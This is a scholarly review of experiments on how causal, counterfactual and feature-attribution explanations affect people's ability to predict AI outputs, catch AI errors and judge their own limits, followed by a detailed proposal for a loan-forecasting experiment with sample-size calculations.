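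In an experiment described by Labarta and colleagues, Lakkaraju and Bastani built an AI that made bail decisions using race and gender, and paired it with a misleading explanation that listed acceptable features instead, such as earlier time in jail. The 41 participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust the AI with this explanation than without it, although its decisions were the same. They seem to have held a false causal belief about the AI, that its decisions depended on the listed features.

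Kaur and colleagues (2020) found something similar when they gave data scientists interpretability tools for a model that predicted adults' incomes from features such as age and education. The tools encouraged even these experts to judge the model quickly, relying on a plausible story instead of examining the model critically. It is easy to tell a story about education and income, whether or not the tools' charts support it.

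These results concern beliefs about the AI, but people might also take an attribution as information about the target system and conclude, for instance, that having a safety deposit box helps someone get a loan. The evidence for this is weaker. In the first of von Zahn and colleagues' experiments, estate agents studied how an AI used the features of apartments to predict prices, but didn't change how they weighed those features in their own predictions. An earlier experiment by Bauer and colleagues (2023) found that explanations of single predictions changed people's ideas about the task only when they confirmed what people already believed. If that holds more widely, the advisers most at risk of this mistake are those who already think a box is a sign of a good customer.

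### "Because" and "if"

Researchers have proposed more than 100 methods for generating counterfactual explanations but have rarely tested them on people. According to a review that Warren and colleagues cite, only 21% of 117 papers on the subject included a test with users, and about 7% tested the specific properties that their method was supposed to have.

Warren and colleagues compared counterfactual explanations with what they call causal ones. Their 127 participants used a simulated app that judged whether somebody was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It used five features: units drunk, body weight, length of the drinking session, gender, and whether the person's stomach was full. In each of 40 training cases, participants predicted the app's verdict and then saw the right answer with one of three texts:

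- The causal group read, for example, that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units.
- The counterfactual group read that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4.
- The control group read only that John was over the limit.

Participants then predicted the verdict in 40 new cases without feedback or explanations. Over both phases, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the counterfactual and control groups differed by a statistically significant amount, about two correct answers in 40. Although the counterfactual group predicted little or no better than the causal group, it trusted the app much more, with an average score of 26 against 20, and was more satisfied with its explanations.

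The names of the groups are misleading. Warren and colleagues wrote each counterfactual by changing one feature of a case step by step until the app's verdict changed, which is an intervention on the app's inputs. The "because" sentence named the same feature but left out the value that would have changed the verdict. By Buijsman's definition, the counterfactual text is an explanation, though a shallow one, and the "because" text is not. So the experiment compared a small causal explanation with a fragment of the same explanation. The group given the complete version did slightly better, as Buijsman would expect, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

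A sentence with the word "because" need not come from a causal model. A developer can put the top feature from a SHAP chart into the same template, and users will not be able to tell. Studies of "causal explanations" are relevant to the proposals of Buijsman and Beckers only if the explanations describe what would happen under some intervention.

The app's formula also defined the correct answers, so the app was never wrong. The experiment therefore measured simulatability but could not measure whether people notice errors.

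Participants did better when the feature was gender or a full stomach than when it was weight, drinking time or units, and they improved between the phases only on the two yes-or-no features. The number of possible values may be the reason, since the materials included 60 different drinking times but only two options for a stomach. This suggests that the adviser would learn about the safety deposit box more easily than about the threshold for income and savings.

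Celar and Byrne (2023) also used an app of this kind. They found that counterfactual explanations did more than causal ones to bring people's own decisions about driving into line with the app's recommendations. This helps users when the app is right, but leads them to rely on wrong advice when it isn't.

Older work also gives little support to the idea that counterfactual explanations help users more than causal ones. Lim and colleagues (2009) compared explanations of why a system did something, why it didn't do something else, how to get a certain output, and what it would do if the input were different. According to Warren and colleagues' summary, all of these helped people more than no explanation, but the what-if explanations were not appreciably better than the rest. Users don't always prefer counterfactuals either, since Cau's loan-approval experiment had almost the reverse result.

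People may also have trouble using a rule they have been given. In a study described by Warren and colleagues, people who had the system's rules in front of them predicted its outputs accurately, but they were slower and made more mistakes when they had to say whether a particular change to an input would alter the output. Definitions of explanatory depth count the questions that an explanation answers correctly, but they don't measure how many of those questions a person can answer with it.

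### Are explanations better than examples?

Users can often learn about an AI by watching what it does. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) used this as the baseline in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*. They generated artificial pictures, so that they knew exactly which attributes an image classifier relied on, and asked 240 people to identify those attributes. Some participants only compared pictures with the classifier's predictions. Others saw either counterfactual pictures, which a neural network had altered to change the prediction, or concept-based explanations.

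The concept-based explanations did worse than the plain comparison. The counterfactual pictures did about as well as the plain comparison overall, but they helped people identify some attributes more accurately.

More experiments should compare causal explanations with letting users change the inputs themselves, which is a harder test than a comparison with no information. The adviser can type different values into her form whenever she likes, so a causal explanation of the AI's inputs has to be better than that, or at least quicker. It has an obvious advantage when users would never think to try the relevant change, such as ticking the box for somebody with small savings.

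### An explanation from a causal model

The clearest test of explanations derived from an explicit causal model used a computer game. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal and colleagues (2020) studied agents that learn to play by trial and error. They built a causal model of how an agent's actions affect the state of the game, and learned the model's equations while the agent was training. Software then used the model to answer questions about why the agent did one thing and not another.

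In a user study, 120 people watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II, received explanations and then predicted what the agents would do next. People who received explanations from a causal model predicted better than people who received two other kinds of explanation.

So an explanation from a causal model can improve simulatability, and researchers had shown this five years before Buijsman and colleagues wrote their remark. Unlike the rules in the apartment experiments, these explanations describe how actions lead to results in the agent's environment. They resemble Beckers's proposal in this respect, although they don't include his protected variables. But a user who can predict an agent's next move may still be unable to tell whether the move is a mistake, and a game with fixed rules is much easier to model than a hospital or a bank.

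### Knowing one's own limits

*Knowing (Not) to Know* provides the most direct evidence on metacognition. Von Zahn and colleagues used SHAP to show people a curve for each feature, rather than the usual bar charts for single cases. Each curve showed how the feature's effect on the AI's prediction varied with the feature's value. These curves average over many cases, but they give some idea of what would happen if a feature changed.

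In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of apartments. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 10% of the actual price. For every apartment, the agents decided in advance whether to rely on their own prediction or on an AI's, which they couldn't see. Some of the agents, chosen at random, had studied the SHAP curves beforehand.

| | No explanation | SHAP curves |
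|---|---|---|
| Expected share of own predictions correct | 54% | 44% |
| Actual share correct | 11% | 14% |
| Cases handed to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Average error of the final predictions | €335,000 | €184,000 |

The agents remained badly overconfident, but less so than before, because their confidence fell and not because their predictions improved. They also seem to have chosen better which cases to keep, as their average error in those cases fell from about €478,000 to €290,000. When agents had to decide about an apartment before seeing any of its details, the curves made no difference to the accuracy of the predictions they kept.

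For the second experiment, von Zahn and colleagues recruited 200 people who worked in finance and insurance, and excluded those who hadn't paid attention. The remaining 152 predicted whether borrowers had repaid 30 loans. Overconfidence fell from 11.8 to 4.2 percentage points, and the share of final predictions that were correct rose from 63.2% to 66%.

This experiment also measured whether people knew which of their predictions were doubtful. Von Zahn and colleagues divided the loans into easy ones, which 80.5% of people in an earlier test had predicted correctly, and hard ones, which 46.2% had predicted correctly. Without explanations, people were 69.8% confident about the easy loans and 67.5% confident about the hard ones. With explanations, they were 66.2% and 61.0% confident. The gap in confidence grew from about 2 points to 5, compared with a gap in accuracy of 34 points in the earlier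 test. This was an improvement, but these professionals still had very little idea which loans they would get wrong.

The results cast some doubt on Buijsman's use of prediction as the test of an explanation, because the estate agents became better at judging their own ability without becoming better at guessing what the AI would predict.

People seem to have lost confidence because the AI's way of predicting surprised them. In the second experiment, confidence fell mainly among people who thought the AI's method differed from their own, and hardly changed among those who saw a close match. A person who learns that the AI uses a factor they have always ignored may start to doubt themselves, which usually helps people who are overconfident.

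But the same thing could happen if the AI's reasoning is bad. Suppose the adviser learns that her AI gives great weight to safety deposit boxes, which she has never considered important. She may conclude that she is a poor judge of customers with boxes and hand those cases to the AI. Von Zahn and colleagues warn that explanations which reflect spurious patterns could mislead people in this way. In their first experiment, the AI working alone had an average error of only €114,000, so handing over more cases was nearly always a good idea. Participants didn't see the AI's predictions until the end, so they never had to catch it making a mistake.

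Other studies also found that people's confidence doesn't always match their performance. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, people used AI to solve logic problems from the American law school admission test. AI improved their scores, but they greatly overestimated how well they had done. This study didn't test explanations. *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (2024) tested explanations from LIME, Integrated Gradients and a third attribution method by asking people to guess how an AI would classify a text. The explanations changed people's accuracy by at least 12.9%, but their confidence didn't follow the same pattern.

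### Skill after the explanations are gone

Few experiments have looked at what people can do once the AI is gone. One of them gives its main result in its title, *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024). It compares such explanations with "unilateral" ones, which give reasons only for the AI's own choice. The researchers expected an AI that criticised every decision after it was made to seem like a micromanager and make people feel less competent.

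The contrast here is between the AI's answer and the one a person is likely to give. Buijsman's contrast is between two inputs, but an explanation could contain both. For a customer with a free box, the adviser might read: "You probably expect a refusal because the savings are small. The AI forecasts approval because there is a box, and would forecast refusal without it." She would see at once where she and the AI disagree, and which fact to check.

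Neither of von Zahn and colleagues' experiments found that people had learned to make better predictions themselves. This doesn't contradict the result on contrastive explanations, because participants in these experiments saw the curves only once, at the start, and got no feedback until the end. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people got feedback on 40 cases, and the counterfactual group kept its small advantage when the explanations stopped. But the session took only about 28 minutes, so it is weak evidence about skills that professionals gain or lose over years.

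Evidence from image-recognition tasks suggests that incorrect explanations lead people to adopt flawed strategies, which continue to hinder them when they work alone.

### How much is still untested?

A dash in the following table means that none of the experiments described here measured that outcome for that kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Predicting the AI | Catching its errors | Knowing one's own limits | Own skill afterwards |
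|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete rule for the AI's inputs | Better if short, worse if long | No better, sometimes worse | – | – |
| Counterfactual or rule with a contrast | Small gain or none | No gain | – | Small gain within one session |
| Causal model of an agent's actions | Better | – | – | – |
| SHAP curves | No change | – | Better | No change |
| Account of a network's internal parts, tested by causal abstraction | – | – | – | – |

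Users had already worked with complete rules for an AI's inputs, counterfactuals and explanations from a causal model. The remark that causal techniques "have yet to be tested empirically" is therefore too sweeping if it means that nobody has shown causal explanations to users. But the researchers didn't describe their work as a test of Buijsman's definition or of causal abstraction, and some didn't use the word "causal".

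However, Buijsman and colleagues were writing specifically about support for metacognitive competence in different domains, and read that way, the remark still fits these experiments. The experiments with causal explanations mostly measured whether people could predict the AI. Results were discouraging in the apartment and insulin studies, which did measure whether people caught the AI's errors. The best evidence of a metacognitive benefit comes from SHAP, a technique that Buijsman and colleagues had hoped to improve on, and it concerns people's knowledge of their own limits, not the AI's.

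The three works that the remark cites have also been tested to different degrees. Parts of Buijsman's account have been tested indirectly, with a good result for prediction and a poor one for catching errors. These experiments have not tested the internal explanations that interest Millière and Buckner, or simplified models that meet Beckers and Halpern's criteria. They also have not tested Beckers's later proposal to tell people what they must leave alone.

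## How the missing test could be run

The missing test has to show whether people who read causal explanations become better at telling when an AI is wrong. An experiment can settle this if four premises are true:

1. Researchers can produce causal explanations for a system that people use.
2. Metacognitive competence shows in behaviour.
3. Researchers can vary the causal content of an explanation while keeping its length and format the same.
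4. The results carry over to other systems and domains.

### Can an experiment test the claim?

Researchers can explain how an AI's output depends on its inputs even though nobody has a complete causal model of a hospital patient or can write out a large neural network as a short rule. They can write the explanation by hand, as Buijsman suggests, and check it by running the AI on altered inputs. They can also choose a system that they understand completely, such as the loan AI. To test Beckers's proposal they also need a causal model of the bank, which they have if they simulate the bank themselves. The assumption that researchers have explanations to show people is weakest for explanations of a network's internal parts, which they have so far worked out mainly for simple tasks.

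One objection to measuring competence through behaviour is that doubts are private, and somebody can reject a wrong output by luck or because they distrust AI in general. A pattern of decisions can rule this out where a single decision can't, because people who guess or distrust the AI will also reject many right outputs. An adviser who understands the AI will reject the forecasts that depend on a free safety deposit box and accept most of the others. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, go further and value an explanation only by how much it improves decisions. That ignores doubts people don't act on, so an experiment should also record their confidence.

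Isolating the effect of causal content is harder, because almost any addition to the screen can change what people do. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Highlighting the words that LIME identified as important raised people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Without the random version, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the explanation. An experiment can control for this with a text that looks like an explanation but contains nothing useful, which psychologists call "placebic". *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reported that people who worked on chess puzzles did significantly better on tests after useful explanations than after placebic ones, so an experiment can detect an effect of content. A causal text will still contain more information than the control about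 what would change the output, but the experiment is meant to test the effect of that information.

Finally, results from a simulated bank may not hold in a hospital, since results differ between tasks. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues that used the same kinds of explanation in two tasks. People did worse with highlighted features than without any AI when the task used tables of personal data, but better when it used short biographies. One experiment therefore can't show that causal explanations help everywhere. But Buijsman and colleagues asked only whether causal explanations "could support" competence in different domains. A clear success in one domain would show that they can, and repeating the experiment in other domains would show where. A failure in one domain would be little evidence about the others, so it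 makes sense to plan for at least two domains from the start, for instance one with tables and one with images.

### Four groups

Participants take the role of the adviser. They first judge 30 past applications, with feedback but no AI, so they learn roughly how the bank decides and that boxes make no difference. All participants read that the bank has begun to give new customers a free box. They then judge 20 new customers. For each, they give their own answer, see the AI's forecast, make a final decision and state their confidence.

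Researchers assign each participant at random to one of four groups, which differ only in the text next to the forecast. Each participant sees only one version because people who saw several kinds of explanation could carry over what they learned from one to the next. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a similar design with five groups, one of which saw only the AI's answer.

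Suppose a customer has an income of 60,000, savings of 10,000 and a free box. The score is −115,000, so the bank will refuse, but the AI forecasts approval. The groups would see the following:

| Group | Text next to the forecast |
|---|---|
| No explanation | None |
| Feature attribution | "The AI forecasts approval. For this customer, the box has a contribution of +0.67, income has −0.33 and savings have −0.33. The box has the largest contribution of the three." |
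| Causal explanation | "The AI forecasts approval because this customer has a box. Without the box, it would forecast refusal. Anyone with a box gets the same forecast, whatever their income and savings." |
| Control text | "The AI forecasts approval for this customer, who has a box. The form has a field for the box. The form's other fields besides the box are income and savings." |

Each text has 30 words. The control text mentions the box as often as the causal one, because merely naming the box could make people think about it.

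The contributions are Shapley values, calculated with approval as 1, refusal as 0 and the same baseline customer as before. They add up to zero because the AI forecasts approval for the baseline customer too. These values are a serious alternative to the causal explanation, since the box is the only feature that counts in favour of approval, but they do not show the participant that the box is enough by itself.

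*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of control text, the explanation of another case. Language models read the texts and judged how far off a forecast of a household's electricity use was. They were right 45% of the time without a text, 48% with the real explanation and 46% with the borrowed one, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Their stated confidence rose slightly with either text. A borrowed explanation has exactly the right style, but it makes false statements about the case, which could mislead people or make them suspicious. A true but uninformative text avoids this problem, though it may sound a little odd.

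### Which errors to include

The AI should make some errors that an explanation could reveal and some that it could not. A possible mix of 20 customers is:

| Customers | Number | AI's forecast | How to catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No box, correct form | 8 | Right | – |
| Free box, score above 0 | 4 | Right | – |
| Free box, score below 0 | 4 | Wrong | Realise that the forecast depends on the box |
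| No box, typing error on the form | 4 | Wrong | Compare the form with the bank statement |

For example, a customer with an income of 60,000 may have savings of 4,000, but the form says 40,000. The AI then calculates a score of 35,000 instead of −145,000. It applies its rule correctly to a wrong number, so no explanation of the rule will expose the mistake. Every customer's file contains a bank statement, and anyone who reads it can notice the error.

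The test includes four customers with a free box and a high score to detect anyone who simply rejects every approval for a customer with a box. That person will catch all four box errors but also reject four correct forecasts.

If the causal explanations work as intended, the causal group will catch more box errors than the other groups and about as many typing errors. If it catches more of both, the texts have probably made people more careful in general. If it catches fewer typing errors, the texts may have reassured people so much that they stopped reading the files. Something similar happened in one experiment by Lukassen and colleagues. They distorted the inputs of the electricity model, which made its forecasts unreliable, and had language models describe the resulting SHAP scores in fluent prose. The readers recognised 30% of the unreliable forecasts without these descriptions and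 only 15% with them.

An AI that is wrong in eight cases out of 20 is much worse than most AIs that people rely on. Participants who notice this may distrust all its answers. Withholding feedback during the cases reduces the problem, but researchers would still need to repeat the experiment with fewer errors to see whether people remain alert.

### Testing people without the AI

After the 20 customers, everyone judges 20 new ones without the AI or any text, and does so again about four weeks later with different customers. Buijsman and colleagues note that the research on people who kept making a biased AI's mistakes included only one unaided task, so it couldn't show how long the mistakes last. Lukassen and colleagues also tested for learning, but their readers were language models, which can't show what people remember after a month. The models saw five solved cases, with or without explanations,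 and then judged a new case that had none. They got 41% right after seeing explanations and 36% otherwise, a difference that again could be chance.

Some customers in the unaided tests should have a free box and a low score. Their cases would show whether participants, especially those in the causal group, have mistaken the AI's rule for the bank's.

The delayed session can end with ten cases in which advisers have the AI again but without the texts. An adviser who still rejects forecasts that depend on the box has learned something about the AI that she can use without the texts. To find out whether using the AI harms people's skill, researchers need a fifth group that works without it throughout.

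One set of customers may be easier than the other, which would look like learning or forgetting. Warren and colleagues dealt with this by having half of each group start with one set and half with the other. They also excluded ten people who failed more than one attention or memory check.

### Testing depth

Buijsman's marks of a deep explanation often go together, but researchers can separate three of them with one sentence that exists in eight versions:

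"[This AI, trained on these records, forecasts / All AIs trained on these records forecast] approval for anyone who has [a deposit box of any size / a small, medium or large box] or whose income + 5 × savings is above [225,000 / 240,000]."

The opening of the explanation refers either to one AI or to all AIs. Researchers train a second AI on the same records and confirm that it has learned the same shortcut, so both versions are true. Participants later use the second AI without an explanation. Those who read the version about all AIs should catch more of its errors.

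The two descriptions of the box differ in how abstract they are. If the bank offers only three sizes, both cover exactly the same customers. Buijsman values abstract variables mainly because they cover more cases, so on his reasoning the two versions should be about equally helpful. He also mentions an opposing view that abstractness is valuable in itself, and a clear advantage for "any size" would support that view.

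Researchers can vary the explanation's accuracy by changing the number at the end. Suppose a customer without a box has an income of 80,000 and savings of 30,000. Their total is 230,000, so the AI forecasts approval, but the version with 240,000 implies that it won't. Participants who read the wrong number should make more mistakes about such customers, and researchers have to tell them the correct number afterwards.

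Two recent experiments have come close to this. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) taught people to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti. Participants saw two examples of each with explanations, then classified six new specimens without explanations. Some explanations merged details that had the same effect, such as "water or mud" instead of "water", and this made people more accurate. Leaving out irrelevant details made them faster. However, the merged explanations covered more cases as well as being more abstract, since people who read "water or mud" also learn that mud would do.

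In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared counterfactuals that named a single value with ones that gave a range, which is a difference in breadth. Their 236 participants estimated house prices with an AI's help. People who saw ranges made smaller errors than people without explanations, while people who saw single values or feature importance scores did not do significantly better. But the differences between the kinds of explanation were not significant, and none of them helped people predict the AI. The group with ranges also left more decisions to the AI. Röber and colleagues treat this as a sign of trust, but it doesn't show whether people relied on the AI in the right cases.

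A test of breadth might also explain an earlier failure. Buijsman reports that van der Waa and colleagues suspected that the rules in their insulin experiment were too narrow, because each applied to only one decision.

### What a negative result would mean

If the causal group catches no more errors than the others, the theory may be wrong, or the explanations may have been false, unclear or unnecessary. Researchers can check each possibility separately.

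Before the experiment, the researchers check that the texts are true by removing the box from several hundred customers' records and seeing whether the AI's forecasts change as described. Explanations of a network's internal parts need the stricter checks that researchers use for causal abstraction. Participants can't do this checking themselves. In the bail experiment described in *How do I fool you?* (2019), the misleading explanations raised trust even though Lakkaraju and Bastani had told people beforehand that the explanations showed only correlations, not causes.

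Researchers can check that the texts are clear by asking people in a pilot study, with the text still in view, what the AI would forecast if this customer had no box. If many get this wrong, the text needs rewriting. The main experiment can include the same question, but everyone has to stay in the analysis whatever they answer. Excluding people who answer wrongly would remove the weakest readers from the causal group and make it look better than it is. Researchers should also check that participants know the box doesn't affect the bank's decision.

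An explanation is unnecessary if people already do as well as they can. Guo and colleagues propose measuring this in three steps:

1. Compare the best possible decisions given all the information about each case with the best possible decisions by someone who knows only how common each answer is. The difference is the most that good use of the information could add.
2. Have people decide without explanations, and calculate how much of that difference remains.
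3. Show other people the explanations and measure how much they actually improve.

In one experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added almost nothing to what people's own judgements already captured, and they brought little or no improvement. Guo and colleagues say that their method would have predicted this beforehand. If participants in a pilot of the loan experiment catch nearly all the box errors without a text, the cases are too easy to test any explanation.

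Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal reasoner never benefits from an explanation that software calculates from the AI's inputs and output. The explanation contains nothing new for this reasoner, who already knows how inputs, outputs and right answers are related. Nobody knows this when the bank has just started giving away boxes, so the proof doesn't make the experiment pointless.

Suppose the texts are true and clear, participants know how the bank decides, and they had room to improve. If they still don't catch more errors, causal explanations of this kind don't support metacognitive competence in this task. Buijsman's account of explanation could still be right if the causal group predicts the AI's behavior better, which is his minimum requirement. If it doesn't, the result also counts against his account.

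### Language models as stand-in users

Pilot studies take time and money, and some researchers now use language models in place of participants. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) repeated Celar and Byrne's experiment on causal and counterfactual explanations with seven models. They reproduced most of the original conclusions, but the results depended on which model they used and on whether its earlier answers were included in its input.

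Kenny and colleagues tested 14 models on five earlier experiments to see whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. One was the experiment by Warren and colleagues on the alcohol limit. Because language models may have learned the formula for blood alcohol, Kenny and colleagues replaced it with invented data and features called x1, x2 and so on. Eight of the 14 models reproduced the human order of the three groups, a better rate than the one in six expected from guessing.

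For the experiment on reliance with tables, only four of the 14 models got the order exactly right, and two or three would be expected to do so by guessing. This result is more relevant to a test of competence than the one for the task with biographies, where the models did so well without help that explanations could hardly make a difference.

A model can be more accurate than people and still rank explanations correctly, as long as its advantage is similar for each. Suppose people catch 60% of errors with attribution and 70% with a causal explanation. A model that catches 85% and 90% ranks them correctly, with advantages of 25 and 20 points, but one that catches 90% and 85% does not. Kenny and colleagues show that the model's ranking matches the human one whenever the two advantages differ by less than the human results do. Models are therefore least reliable as stand-ins for users when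 the human results are close, as they may well be for causal explanation and attribution.

Asking one language model many times doesn't reproduce the differences between people, so researchers can't use it to work out how many participants they need. A model's stated confidence is also poor evidence about human doubts. Outside explanation research, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users of an AI agent with real participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and concluded that the simulated users were unreliable substitutes. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models to test explanations on a large scale, but says that these models don't replace studies with people. Kenny and colleagues say the same. Simulated participants are most useful for finding confusing texts and dropping weak versions before real participants see them.

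### How many people

Suppose appropriate reliance, here the share of decisions in which people follow a right output or override a wrong one, is 60% in one group and 70% in another. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of independent decisions that they need in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

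The value 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The second bracket measures how much single decisions vary, and the last bracket is the difference to detect.

Twenty decisions by one person are not independent, because a cautious person tends to be cautious every time. If the correlation between two decisions by the same person is 0.1, the number has to rise by a factor of:

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

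This gives about 1,024 decisions per group, or 52 people making 20 decisions each. Having each person judge 40 customers would only lower this to 44 people per group.

But this calculation treats all decisions alike, while the experiment is mainly about the errors that an explanation could reveal. In the proposed mix, only four of the 20 customers are of this kind. To detect a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of such errors that people catch, researchers need the following numbers:

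| Revealable errors per person | Decisions about them per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 671 | 68 |
| 4 | 459 | 115 |
| 2 | 389 | 195 |
| 1 | 353 | 353 |

The numbers are the same for a rise from 30% to 40%. With a more realistic AI that makes one error that can be revealed in every 20 cases, the experiment needs almost seven times as many people as the simple calculation gives.

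The causal group also has to outperform three other groups. If the study has an 80% chance of detecting each difference, its chance of detecting all three is much lower. Raising the chance for each to 90% requires 154 people per group, or 616 in total. If a quarter of participants don't return after four weeks, researchers have to recruit 206 per group to keep 154 for the delayed test.

The test of depth needs fewer people because every participant counts in all three comparisons. With 13 people for each of the eight versions, each comparison is between two groups of 52, enough to detect a difference of ten points across all 20 decisions. Testing whether one mark of depth matters more when another is present would take about four times as many people.

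Even these numbers may be too low. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI, which found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. If the true difference is five points instead of ten, the simple calculation gives 213 people per group instead of 52. Warren and colleagues planned for 126 people in total, enough to detect a medium-sized effect, and found a difference of only about two answers in 40.

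If every participant judges the same four customers with box errors, one unusual customer can distort the result, however many people take part. Researchers should draw each participant's customers from a large pool and use a statistical model that allows for differences between customers and between participants.

### Which results would favour which explanation

Researchers should publish their interpretation of the possible results before they collect any data. A reasonable version is:

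| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The causal group catches more box errors than all three other groups and follows as many right forecasts | Favours causal explanations |
| The attribution group does this instead | Favours attribution |
| The causal and attribution groups do equally well, and better than the other two | Favours attribution in practice, because it is easier to produce |
| All three groups with a text do equally well, and better than the group without one | Favours neither, since any text about the box is enough |
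| The causal group rejects more right and wrong forecasts alike | Favours neither, since the texts only made people suspicious |
| The causal group predicts the AI better but catches no more errors | Supports Buijsman's account of explanation, but not the claim about competence |
| All four groups do equally well | Favours neither |

If the causal group's advantage disappears as soon as the texts are removed, the explanations support competence only during use. An advantage that remains after four weeks would be the strongest result in favour of causal explanations.

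"Equally well" has to mean that any difference between the groups is too small to matter. The lack of a significant difference isn't enough, because a small experiment will nearly always produce that result. Lukassen and colleagues decided in advance that effects within roughly five percentage points in either direction were too small to matter, and required a 95% probability that the true effect was within that range. In one of their comparisons the probability was only 35%, so the result was inconclusive. The loan experiment would need about 230 people in each group to show that appropriate reliance differs by less than five points, more than four times as many as it would need to detect a difference of ten points.
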